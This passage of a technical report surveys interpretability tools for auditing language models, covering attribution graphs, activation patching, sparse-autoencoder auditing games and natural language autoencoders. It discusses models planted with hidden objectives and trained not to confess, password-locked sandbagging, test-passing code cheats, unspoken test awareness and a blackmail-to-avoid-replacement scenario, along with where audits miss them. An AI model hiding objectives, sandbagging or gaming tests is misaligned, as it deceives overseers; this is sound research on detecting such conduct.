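| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The attribution graph is a much better summary than a list of top features. It ranks nodes by estimated influence, which predicted the effect of removing a feature significantly better than activation size did. It also keeps whole paths, and its error nodes and completeness score show how much is missing. On a request for malware with scrambled spelling, for example, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so a researcher could see that the graph did not explain why the model refused.

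After pruning, people group similar nodes by hand and draw a simplified diagram of the parts they find most interesting. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams often omit parts that are necessary but dull, such as features for "this is a math problem". Most readers see only the diagram, so the 20% loss from pruning understates what they are missing.

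Attribution graphs would also probably miss the crucial step in the name-completion task, which is choosing whether to attend to "Mary" or "John", since both names came earlier in the sentence. The method takes from the original model which earlier tokens each attention head attends to, and does not explain why. Ameisen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led the model to predict "Sally", but not why the attention heads attended to that token.

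*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even for those prompts, they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The paper warns that an audit using this method would have a very significant chance of missing the computation that matters for safety, so finding no problems would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

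Later researchers have automated some of the reading. *ADAG* (2026) had a language model describe groups of nodes in a graph for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model's descriptions of what activated the groups were about as good as people's, and its descriptions of their effects on the output were much better, although *ADAG* kept the best of 20 attempts each time. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) produced graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting they were. People reviewed the top ten and found two worth presenting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text had not mentioned water. This is a sensible way to look for good examples, but no person reviewed the other 990 graphs, and an auditor might need one that GPT-5.4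 rated low.

A graph also explains only the outputs the researcher starts from, usually the most likely tokens. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small part of a model, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the top of the full model's output distribution. This is encouraging for explaining the most likely answer, but the same small part may not determine the unlikely answers, which could include the harmful ones.

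### Patching along a single direction

Because a graph describes a replacement for the model, Ameisen and colleagues test its claims by intervening on the original. Makelov and colleagues showed that even a successful intervention can credit the wrong part. They studied patching along a single direction v, which leaves the rest of the activation alone:

patched activation = h_B + (p_A − p_B) v

Here h_B is the activation on prompt B, and p_A and p_B measure how far the activations on prompts A and B extend along v. If the output changes as though the prompt had been A, a researcher might conclude that the model stores the difference between the prompts in the direction v.

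Makelov and colleagues give a tiny network as a counterexample. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output is always x. The first hidden value is disconnected, because the output does not depend on it. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but never varies. Only the third normally carries the input to the output. The table shows attempts to make the network treat an input of 1 as though it were 5.

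| | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input of 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary input of 5 | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Input of 1, patched along the third value | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Input of 1, patched along an equal mix of the first two | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The last patch works perfectly without changing the value that normally carries the signal. The disconnected value differs between the two inputs, and the patch uses that difference to switch on the dormant value. The network never reaches this state on its own, because the dormant value is 0 on every ordinary input.

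A similar result appeared in GPT-2 small. The experiment used pairs of prompts that listed the two names in opposite orders to try to change the model's signal about which name was repeated. If a patch succeeds, the model gives the repeated name instead of the correct one. A search looked for the direction with the strongest effect, first in the neuron block of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. It then covered the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, just after layer 8.

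| What they patched | Fall in the correct name's lead | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole neuron block | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

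If the lead falls by more than 100%, the repeated name is ahead on average. Patching the whole neuron block slightly helped the correct name, while patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the lead. Most of that effect disappeared without the direction's disconnected part, which cannot influence the output by itself. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the residual stream direction carries the signal and the neuron block direction does not.

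The same thing can happen when researchers edit facts. Makelov and colleagues show that changing a model's answer along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of its weights. Such an edit can therefore succeed in a layer that does not store the fact, so its success is poor evidence of where the fact is stored.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed the search procedure, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that even good directions can fail the test of removing the disconnected part. When they apply the test to the tiny network's third hidden value, which everyone agrees carries the signal, they get an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

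Their figure depends on not rescaling what remains of the direction to length one. The patching formula requires rescaling, which makes the output 5, so the direction passes the test. But with rescaling, the mix of the first two values also passes, so the test does not separate the good direction from the bad one in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial here, because another choice of axes would swap the directions' roles. Their argument therefore depends on the GPT-2 results, where the test did separate the two directions and patching the whole block provides a second check.

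Wu and colleagues also object that flipping 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, because a patch can remove half of a tiny lead without changing what the model does. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several parts of the model share this signal, so a part matters if patching it consistently removes almost half of the lead, even if that rarely flips the answer. This seems right, since the average lead of 3.5 is large enough to make the correct name about 33 times as likely as the repeated one.

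The reply's own experiments are evidence against crediting any single head. Wu and colleagues looked for a direction carrying the position signal in the attention heads of layer 8. When they left out one head at a time, heads 6 and 10 mattered most, as earlier work had found. But no single head was enough to flip any answers, and these two together flipped less than 20%. Wu and colleagues conclude that all the heads in the layer contribute. Head 9 in layer 9, which restored the whole gap in Munigety's experiment, could not change the name by itself in theirs. Munigety replaced the head's entire output and measured the lead, while Wu and colleagues changed one direction and counted flipped answers. A head that is nearly sufficient on one test can therefore have no effect by itself on another, even if it is called "the most important head".

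An auditor who finds a direction that switches a behaviour on or off can check it, for example, by patching the whole component to see whether the effect survives, or by comparing the patched activations with those on ordinary inputs. In GPT-2, the patch made the neuron block add a strong position signal to the residual stream, in the opposite direction from the weak one it normally adds. The direction may still be useful for controlling the model, but a monitor that tracks it to detect the behaviour could be tracking a part that the model does not normally use.

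## Audits of models with planted behaviours

To test whether a summary helps auditors reach the right conclusion about a model, researchers train a hidden trait into a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the trait is, and count how often they find it. Label scores and patching experiments test only whether the summary describes the network accurately.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes the best-known of these games, in which four teams of people investigated a model that exploited flaws in reward models. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training, and it should give higher scores to the answers that people prefer. Researchers at Anthropic had trained the language model on invented documents about roughly 50 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate where it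 doesn't belong. The model learned to write answers that a flawed reward model would score highly, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams worked out its objective.

The auditors' evidence came from conversations with the model, its training data and an SAE. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that the teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team that had no access to the data. But this comparison can't separate the value of the SAE features from the value of the data. The invented documents described the flaws in plain English, so a team that found those documents would hardly have needed to read activations.

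*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic had trained the SAE on the invented documents, which gave it a good chance of learning a feature for their subject. An outside auditor would usually lack this advantage. Unusual prompting also sometimes revealed the secret. When researchers had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2% of samples disclosed something about the flaws, compared with 11.4% when they had it continue a third-person description of an assistant. At those rates, 100 generated user messages or ten third-person continuations would have about a 70% chance of containing a clue.

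### Feature 30277

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it not to confess. Both kinds of prompting then almost always failed. They also tried a public SAE that Goodfire had trained on the original Llama, without the invented documents. They summed each feature's activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn across all the prompts in one of their training sets, then examined the 20 features with the largest totals.

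Feature 30277 fired where the model exploited a flaw, for example by putting a country's population in brackets, adding needless decimal places, recommending films or urging the user to vote. It also fired on the invented documents. But on ordinary chats in the original Llama, it fired mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so a label based on those chats would have misled an auditor. The useful evidence was the list of tokens on which the feature fired in the altered model.

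The researchers already knew which flaws to look for. An auditor who didn't know would have seen a feature for populations, decimals, films and voting, and might have thought it was a meaningless mixture or the most suspicious item on the list. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team find the objective.

### What AuditBench's SAE tool leaves out

A team of people can audit a given model only once, because afterwards they know what was planted in it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that do the auditing instead, one of which found seven of ten planted behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to compare auditing tools on 56 models.

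Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers trained half of the models on conversations that show the behaviour and half on documents that describe it. They then trained every model not to confess to its behaviour, using a weaker method for half of each group and a stronger one for the rest.

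The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under audit, and in most tests it also had one other tool. At the end of each audit it listed ten possible hidden behaviours, and the audit succeeded if any of them matched the planted one. The auditor audited each model 16 times with each tool.

The SAE tool returns a fixed list of features, and the agent can't choose the prompts used to produce it. Each step in producing the list discards some information.

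| Step | What the agent can no longer see |
|---|---|
| Run 50 fixed, generic prompts | Anything the model does only in other situations |
| Read the activations at layer 50 | What the other layers compute |
| Convert them with an SAE trained on the original Llama | Whatever this SAE fails to reconstruct, perhaps including what the new training added |
| Keep the 50 largest features at each token | Weaker features, however relevant |
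| Discard features whose labels sound low-level or grammatical | Clues in wording, punctuation and layout |
| Discard tokens whose features don't share a theme | Relevant features among unrelated ones |
| Show the labels | Whatever else activates each feature |

Some of these losses could be serious. One planted behaviour is to become more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. A feature for exclamation marks might be a good clue to it, but the filter for grammatical features could remove that feature. The cut-off at 50 also relies on large activations mattering most, which was not the case in Templeton and colleagues' basketball example.

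Still, the filters are meant to remove noise. A language model scored how well the features at each token fitted a common theme, and the researchers discarded tokens that scored below 0.4. They chose this threshold after testing 11 values on 12 of the models. Lower values let in too much noise, and higher ones removed too many tokens.

### Success rates with and without the tool

The most successful tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. They had the model continue raw text without the chat format, write the user's message, or complete a reply that the auditor had started. These methods did well only when a second model wrote many varied prompts for them.

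| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| User messages, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Supplied openings, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

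The SAE tool gave little benefit on any type of model. As a group, the five tools that read or change activations did best on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. On these models they averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confession, they did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone.

The SAE tool's best result was on a model that argues against regulating AI. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the SAE tool. The tool's list included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. An improvement this large would occur by chance in about one comparison in 130. Although the researchers picked this example from 56 models, the improvement is probably real because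 the feature labels clearly relate to the behaviour. However, the researchers had used this model, along with 11 others, to tune the filter, and two of the prompting tools found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits.

An audit counts as a success in these results even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong, and in a real audit those would be nine false accusations. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the results can't show how often a tool would lead auditors to suspect a model that has none.

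The agent also gets no credit for finding a real flaw that nobody planted. In an early version of the benchmark, a mistake in the training data led some models to finish their answer and then write the user's reply. This happened in a fifth of the audits the researchers scanned. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

### Suspicious features in honest and dishonest models

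*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include innocent models alongside ones that sandbagged, meaning that they hid an ability during a test. Two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, did worse than they could on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The auditors, who didn't use SAEs, judged only one model correctly at first and two once they could retrain the models.

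After the game, when everyone knew the answers, the researchers applied Goodfire's SAE to Cedar, Oak and the original Llama 3.3 70B, which both were made from. They had no suitable SAE for the game's three innocent models. The table gives the total activation of four features on the test transcripts, with each feature's rank in brackets. The number of transcripts varied somewhat between models, so the totals are only roughly comparable.

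| Label | Original Llama | Cedar | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a programming error and its solution | 66 (5th) | 738 (1st) | 169 (1st) |
| Explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request | 321 (1st) | not in top ten | 144 (2nd) |
| Careful explanation with hedging | not in top ten | 236 (4th) | 87 (4th) |
| Rejecting the user's request | not in top ten | not in top ten | 80 (5th) |

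The original Llama wasn't sandbagging and had not explicitly refused anything in these tests, yet its strongest feature has perhaps the most incriminating label in the table. An auditor might well be suspicious of features for errors, hedging and refusal in a model that should be doing its best. An auditor who read only the top feature of each model could therefore have wrongly accused the original Llama of sandbagging.

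The labels look unreliable here. The researchers also ran the models on 100 harmless everyday requests. In Cedar, the "programming error" feature was among the ten strongest on all 100, and a feature labelled "Indonesian and Malay language grammatical particles" was among them on 81. The requests were in English, so the second label can't explain why that feature fires in Cedar. There is little reason to trust the "programming error" label much more.

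The red team, who built the models, had trained Oak to overuse double negatives and to repeat the options in multiple-choice questions, as harmless habits that might mislead auditors. Features related to these habits appeared near the top of Oak's list as well, and an auditor cannot tell from their rank whether they have anything to do with sandbagging.

A feature with a more relevant label, feature 17006 ("the assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information"), did not make Cedar's list. It was more active in Cedar on the tests than on everyday requests, and this contrast was stronger than in the original Llama or in Cedar with its password. But this was partly because the feature was unusually inactive in Cedar on everyday requests, and the contrast correlated only weakly with how much Cedar held back on each test. The researchers found the feature by looking for labels about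 errors, hedging and refusal, after they knew which models had planted behaviours.

Taylor and colleagues remained "largely divided" on how useful SAEs would have been during the game. They suggest switching off or strengthening suspicious features and checking whether the model's test results change, which would be better evidence than the labels.

### Comparison with a panel of other models

The "programming error" feature looks much more informative when Cedar is compared with the original Llama, where the feature's total was less than a tenth as large. The auditors in the game could not make this comparison because they had no access to the original. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) proposes comparing a new model with a panel of other models instead.

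They train one SAE on several models at once, so that all of them share a single list of features, which people need to interpret only once. When a new model arrives, the panel and the new model read the same text. A simple linear formula then predicts the new model's activation from the panel's features, and the remainder is

r(x) = h(x) − D z(x)

Here h(x) is the new model's activation on text x, z(x) is the list of panel features active on x, and D is the fitted formula. A second SAE looks for features in r(x). The auditor gets one report on how the new model uses familiar features and another on what the panel does not cover.

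Wu and Che tested this by planting three objectives, one at a time, in Mistral and Qwen, two open models with about seven billion parameters each. The objectives were to promote an invented dessert, to defend Ptolemy's astronomy and to advocate for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Wu and Che ranked features by how much more they fired on transcripts that showed the objective than on similar harmless ones. The best feature for the planted objective always came first in the remainder. In Mistral, it ranked 12th on average in an ordinary SAE and ninth in a crosscoder, an SAE trained on a pair of models. With either of these, an auditor would usually have had to read past the top feature to find the objective, but reading the top 20 would usually have been enough.

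However, this test was not blind, because an auditor who could collect transcripts that showed the objective would already know what it was. Wu and Che also trained the second SAE on those transcripts, whereas the ordinary SAE and the crosscoder learned from 400 million tokens. Some of the improvement may come from that difference. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary SAE trained on the same transcripts, without removing what the panel covers.

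An intervention supports the link between these features and the behaviour. The planted objective appeared in every relevant answer before the researchers suppressed the directions of six features from the remainder, and in none afterwards. The harmless prompts never produced the objective even without suppression, so they can't show whether suppression damaged anything else. Wu and Che acknowledge that suppression can make answers generic.

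A large remainder is not suspicious in itself, since the panel's features left 59% of the variance unexplained in the ordinary version of Mistral and 73% in Qwen. The method also treats whatever the whole panel shares as normal, so if every model on the panel flatters users, flattery will not stand out. But the separate report at least shows the auditor how much the familiar features leave unexplained, as error nodes do in an attribution graph.

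### Lost, absent or misread evidence

An auditor using SAE features can fail because the summary omitted the evidence, because the features never contained it, or because the auditor had the evidence and misused it. Each failure needs a different remedy, and the experiments differ in which failures they can detect.

AuditBench is best at detecting misuse. One of its models cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the tests. The SAE tool listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a good clue. But the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding, and did not check for this kind of cheating. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues call such failures a "tool-to-agent gap". They explain that the agent has to pick out the relevant features from long lists without knowing what to look for.

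A poor tool can also keep agents from doing better work. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Stronger agents may avoid some of this, since these ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model even at the time of the tests.

To measure the gap, the researchers also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether each output pointed to it. This overstates what an auditor could learn, because a clue is easier to recognise once one knows the answer. In a fairer test, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to guess the behaviour from the outputs alone. But for the SAE tool, both tests used the single prompt "What is your goal?" instead of the 50 prompts used to produce the agent's list, so they don't show exactly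 how much evidence the agent received.

AuditBench can't easily show why an agent receives no useful clue. For example, one model praises everything that Anthropic's researchers show it and behaves normally with everyone else. None of the tools that read or change activations helped to find this behaviour. Having the model write user messages worked in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, because the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic. The simplest explanation for the other tools' failure is that the 50 generic prompts did not trigger the behaviour. If so, even a complete list of the features active on those prompts might have contained nothing useful.

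For the model that argues against AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 14 of 16 audits with a tool that describes activations in text, and in eight with the SAE tool. Both tools used the same 50 prompts, so the activations probably held more evidence than the agent got from the SAE tool. But the text tool read layer 40 and the SAE tool read layer 50, so the evidence could have been lost through the choice of layer, the SAE, the ranking, the filters or the agent's reading of the labels.

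The tests used to choose the filter's threshold can't show whether the filter removes evidence. The researchers chose the threshold at which the remaining outputs most often gave strong evidence. That rate can rise when a filter removes noise, even if it also removes some evidence.

In the sandbagging tests, ranking Cedar's features by size left out one that had at least a weak connection with the behaviour. In Oak, the same feature was about as active with the password as without it. Probes that read the activations directly did no better at telling Oak's two states apart, although the researchers had trained them on examples from a different model prompted to sandbag. Oak's layer-50 activations may contain no readable sign of sandbagging, in which case a longer list of features would not have helped. A short list would more clearly have lost evidence from Wu and Che's ordinary SAE, whose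 features for the planted objectives ranked 12th on average.

Researchers who know the planted behaviour could tell these explanations apart by training three probes to detect it, using the same prompts for each. One would use the full activations, one all the SAE's features, and one only the features that survive the filters. If the probe on the activations works but the probe on all the features does not, the SAE lost the signal. If only the probe on the surviving features fails, the ranking or the filters removed it. If all three work and the agent still fails, the problem is the labels or how the agent used them. AuditBench's models are public, so other researchers could run this test on them.

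## Turning whole activations into text

When auditing AuditBench's model that argues against regulating AI, the agent found the planted behaviour more often with a tool that describes activations in sentences than with a list of SAE features. A sentence can connect ideas that a list keeps separate, but it can also leave things out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) describes a method that penalises omissions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into text, and training rewards the text only if a second model can rebuild the activation from it. Slava Chalnev had independently developed a closely related method.

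### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and it writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only this description and outputs a list of numbers as long as the activation. Training tries to reduce

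error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstructor's version, and the double bars stand for length. The method first scales every activation to length one.

A copy of the model that hasn't been trained to read activations writes nonsense when given one in place of a token. The researchers therefore showed Claude Opus 4.5 short pieces of text and asked it to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists.

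Reinforcement learning then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of activations from a corpus, about 95% of which resembles the text that language models first learn from.
2. Have the verbalizer describe each activation.
3. Have the reconstructor rebuild each activation from its description.
4. Adjust the verbalizer to favour descriptions that led to small errors, and adjust the reconstructor to make its errors smaller.

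An additional penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting into unreadable text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the share of the activations' variance that the reconstructor recovers, much as Munigety did for SAE features. The first stage recovers 30% to 40%, and the finished NLAs recover 60% to 80%. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs recovered a similar share, 65%, using up to 300 features per token, although the models and layers differ.

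The main NLAs read a layer two thirds of the way through Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 NLA recovered the smallest share but did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contain information known to be in the text. The share recovered is therefore a doubtful way to compare NLAs for different models.

Two models trained together might develop a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The reconstructor then recovered only slightly less of the activation, so most of the useful information is in the words' ordinary meaning.

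### Large and small omissions

The email example from the start of this report shows why an NLA differs from a list of top features. A business-letter feature had value 3, and four fraud-related features had value 2 each. Suppose a sixth feature, at right angles to the others, responds to a planted trigger and has value 0.5. If the reconstructor rebuilds exactly what the description conveys, the errors are as follows.

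| What the description conveys | Share of squared length missing |
|---|---|
| The business letter | 64% |
| The fraud | 37% |
| The business letter and the fraud | 1% |
| All three | 0% |

Someone who lists only the top feature is not penalized for leaving out the fraud, but a verbalizer that left it out would receive a much lower reward than one that mentioned both the top feature and the fraud.

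But adding the trigger reduces the error by only one percentage point. Squared error weights components by the square of their size, so a component a quarter as large as another counts one sixteenth as much, regardless of how either affects the model's output. NLAs still leave 20% to 40% of the variance unrecovered after training, so their descriptions could easily omit a component this small. If the trigger also appeared in only one activation in 10,000, describing it would reduce the average error by about one part in a million, and training would do almost nothing to teach the NLA to describe it.

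The verbalizer can also leave out anything the reconstructor can infer from the rest of the description. If pressure to pay quickly nearly always accompanies changed bank details in the training text, a description that mentions only one may be enough to reconstruct both. An auditor reading it would then see only that one.

Still, an NLA doesn't always miss small or rare signals. The verbalizer starts with the studied model's own knowledge and can sometimes describe concepts that don't appear in its training text, but the training objective doesn't guarantee that it will.

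### Case studies from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, including to examine why early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. For one such prompt, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka", the most obvious clue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model later used and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

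The researchers suspected that somebody had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They then found training data like this. This is the most convincing case study because the descriptions led to a correct prediction about something outside the model.

In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. This was consistent with an attribution graph, in which features for numbers ending in 91 were active from the original question onwards and outweighed a feature for the tool's answer.

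The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. They infer the lack of a plan from the absence of earlier mentions of deception. The attribution graph supports their account of the arithmetic, but not this inference.

The researchers tested other descriptions by editing them and checking whether the model's output changed. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description of the activation at the line break mentioned "rabbit", apparently a planned rhyme. They changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's real activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.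 Replacing the real activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no such effect in Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently in Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

Adding a "mouse" direction might make the word "mouse" more likely whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did when steered with a random direction. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so this is better evidence that the description identified something the model used. However,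 the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the experiment does not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. Auditors can search the model's written reasoning for signs that it has, but the model may recognise a test without writing that down. In one test, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced, but chose not to. In one transcript, its written reasoning didn't mention any suspicion of a test, while an NLA description of its activations described the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

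To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had a language model grade the descriptions. They counted the transcript as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts were test-aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives some of the rates:

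| Type of transcript | Test-aware according to the NLA |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Ordinary conversations on Claude.ai | under 1% |

Counting a transcript as test-aware when any one of its 50 descriptions is flagged could produce many false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would count as test-aware by mistake. The rate for ordinary conversations suggests that errors are rarer than this, at least in those conversations.

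Nobody can directly observe whether a model interprets a situation as a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect that interpretation. They steered the model towards or away from a direction associated with testing, and the NLA's rate rose or fell as expected in all six evaluations. This is partly a check that the verbalizer can recognise a direction the researchers added. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests, without steering the activations. The rate stayed the same or fell in every evaluation, although several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

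This is good evidence that the measure responds to how test-like a situation appears, but weaker evidence about what the model does with that information. In one description that counted as test-aware, the text was "consistent with swebench task format", but a model could recognise a benchmark's format without changing its behaviour.

The measure also misses cases. In the blackmail test, the NLA's rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested. Sampling only fifty tokens from a response several thousand tokens long may explain some of the misses, but even the descriptions for tokens next to an open mention did not refer to a test. If none of the descriptions for a transcript mention testing, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model had not recognised the test.

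### A hidden objective without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the model from Anthropic's earlier auditing game, a model that exploited flaws in reward models. To win, the auditor, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to establish that the model knew its odd habits were documented reward-model flaws. The researchers trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that excluded the invented documents about these flaws.

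Anthropic reports that the agent won 12% to 15% of the time when it had the NLA but no access to the model's training data. Without the NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had features for particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA's text sometimes described that idea, and occasionally mentioned the fictional Oxford study from which the model had learned about it.

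This is direct evidence that descriptions of whole activations can reveal something that SAE features miss. The agent still failed at least 85% of the time, even though the researchers chose a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model flaws. Descriptions from an NLA trained at a later layer mentioned individual habits but not what connected them, and an outside auditor would not know in advance which layer to read. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. This seems fair because the old rules favoured evidence from training data, but it probably improved the NLA's results.

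When agents had access to the model's full training data, they did better with the NLA than without it. But when they could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well by itself and the NLA added nothing. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the model's input. For the rabbit couplet, one description included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. The false claims are usually related to the subject of the text. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records included the name of a source that the passage did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, while the quality of the writing declined.

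Training does not directly discourage such inventions, because the error depends only on the original and rebuilt activations. Suppose the verbalizer mentions King Jungjong whenever a text is about Korean court records. The reconstructor can learn that "Jungjong" means Korean court records, and rebuild the activation well even when the text doesn't mention him. Translating the description into French would not expose the problem, since the French version would still name the king.

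To test how much the reconstructor relies on false claims, the researchers deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims about a related subject increased it more than deleting unrelated false ones. The second result is consistent with false details sometimes carrying true general information. Both patterns are too noisy for the change in error to reliably show whether any single claim is true.

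Readers can easily catch false claims about the input text by checking the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* notes that if the input is a baking recipe and the description is about dogs, the description is probably wrong, but one can't rule out that the model was representing dogs. The verbalizer might also include its own inferences from an activation and present them as the model's. It was first trained on another model's guesses about what a language model would be thinking, which may have biased its later descriptions in unknown ways.

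Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting general themes more than details, and trusting claims more when they recur at several tokens. Both rules worked on average for claims about the text. But they also make an auditor more likely to dismiss a brief, specific signal, such as a reference to a trigger at a single token. Testing such a reference further would be safer.

The verbalizer may be unable to put some information into words. The researchers mention planted triggers as a possible example, since a model might not be able to describe its own trigger even when other methods can detect it in the activations.

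### Questions and generated examples

An activation oracle is a language model that answers a researcher's questions about an activation, such as whether the model that produced it is aware of being tested. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the name in 2025. A researcher can ask an oracle about a particular concern that an NLA might never mention. However, the researcher must know what to ask, and the oracle may guess its answer from the question. An NLA mentioning Russian without prompting is stronger evidence than an oracle answering "yes" when asked about Russian.

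Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle made up an explanation involving memorable brand names. These oracles were trained simply, on one narrow set of questions, so better-trained ones may be more reliable. Starting the training from an NLA's verbalizer improved the oracles, but another form of preparation that took less compute often worked about as well.

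De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, take a different approach. Their generator receives a direction and writes ordinary text intended to activate it. The score for a text x and a direction v is

s(v, x) = max over t of cos(v, hₜ(x))

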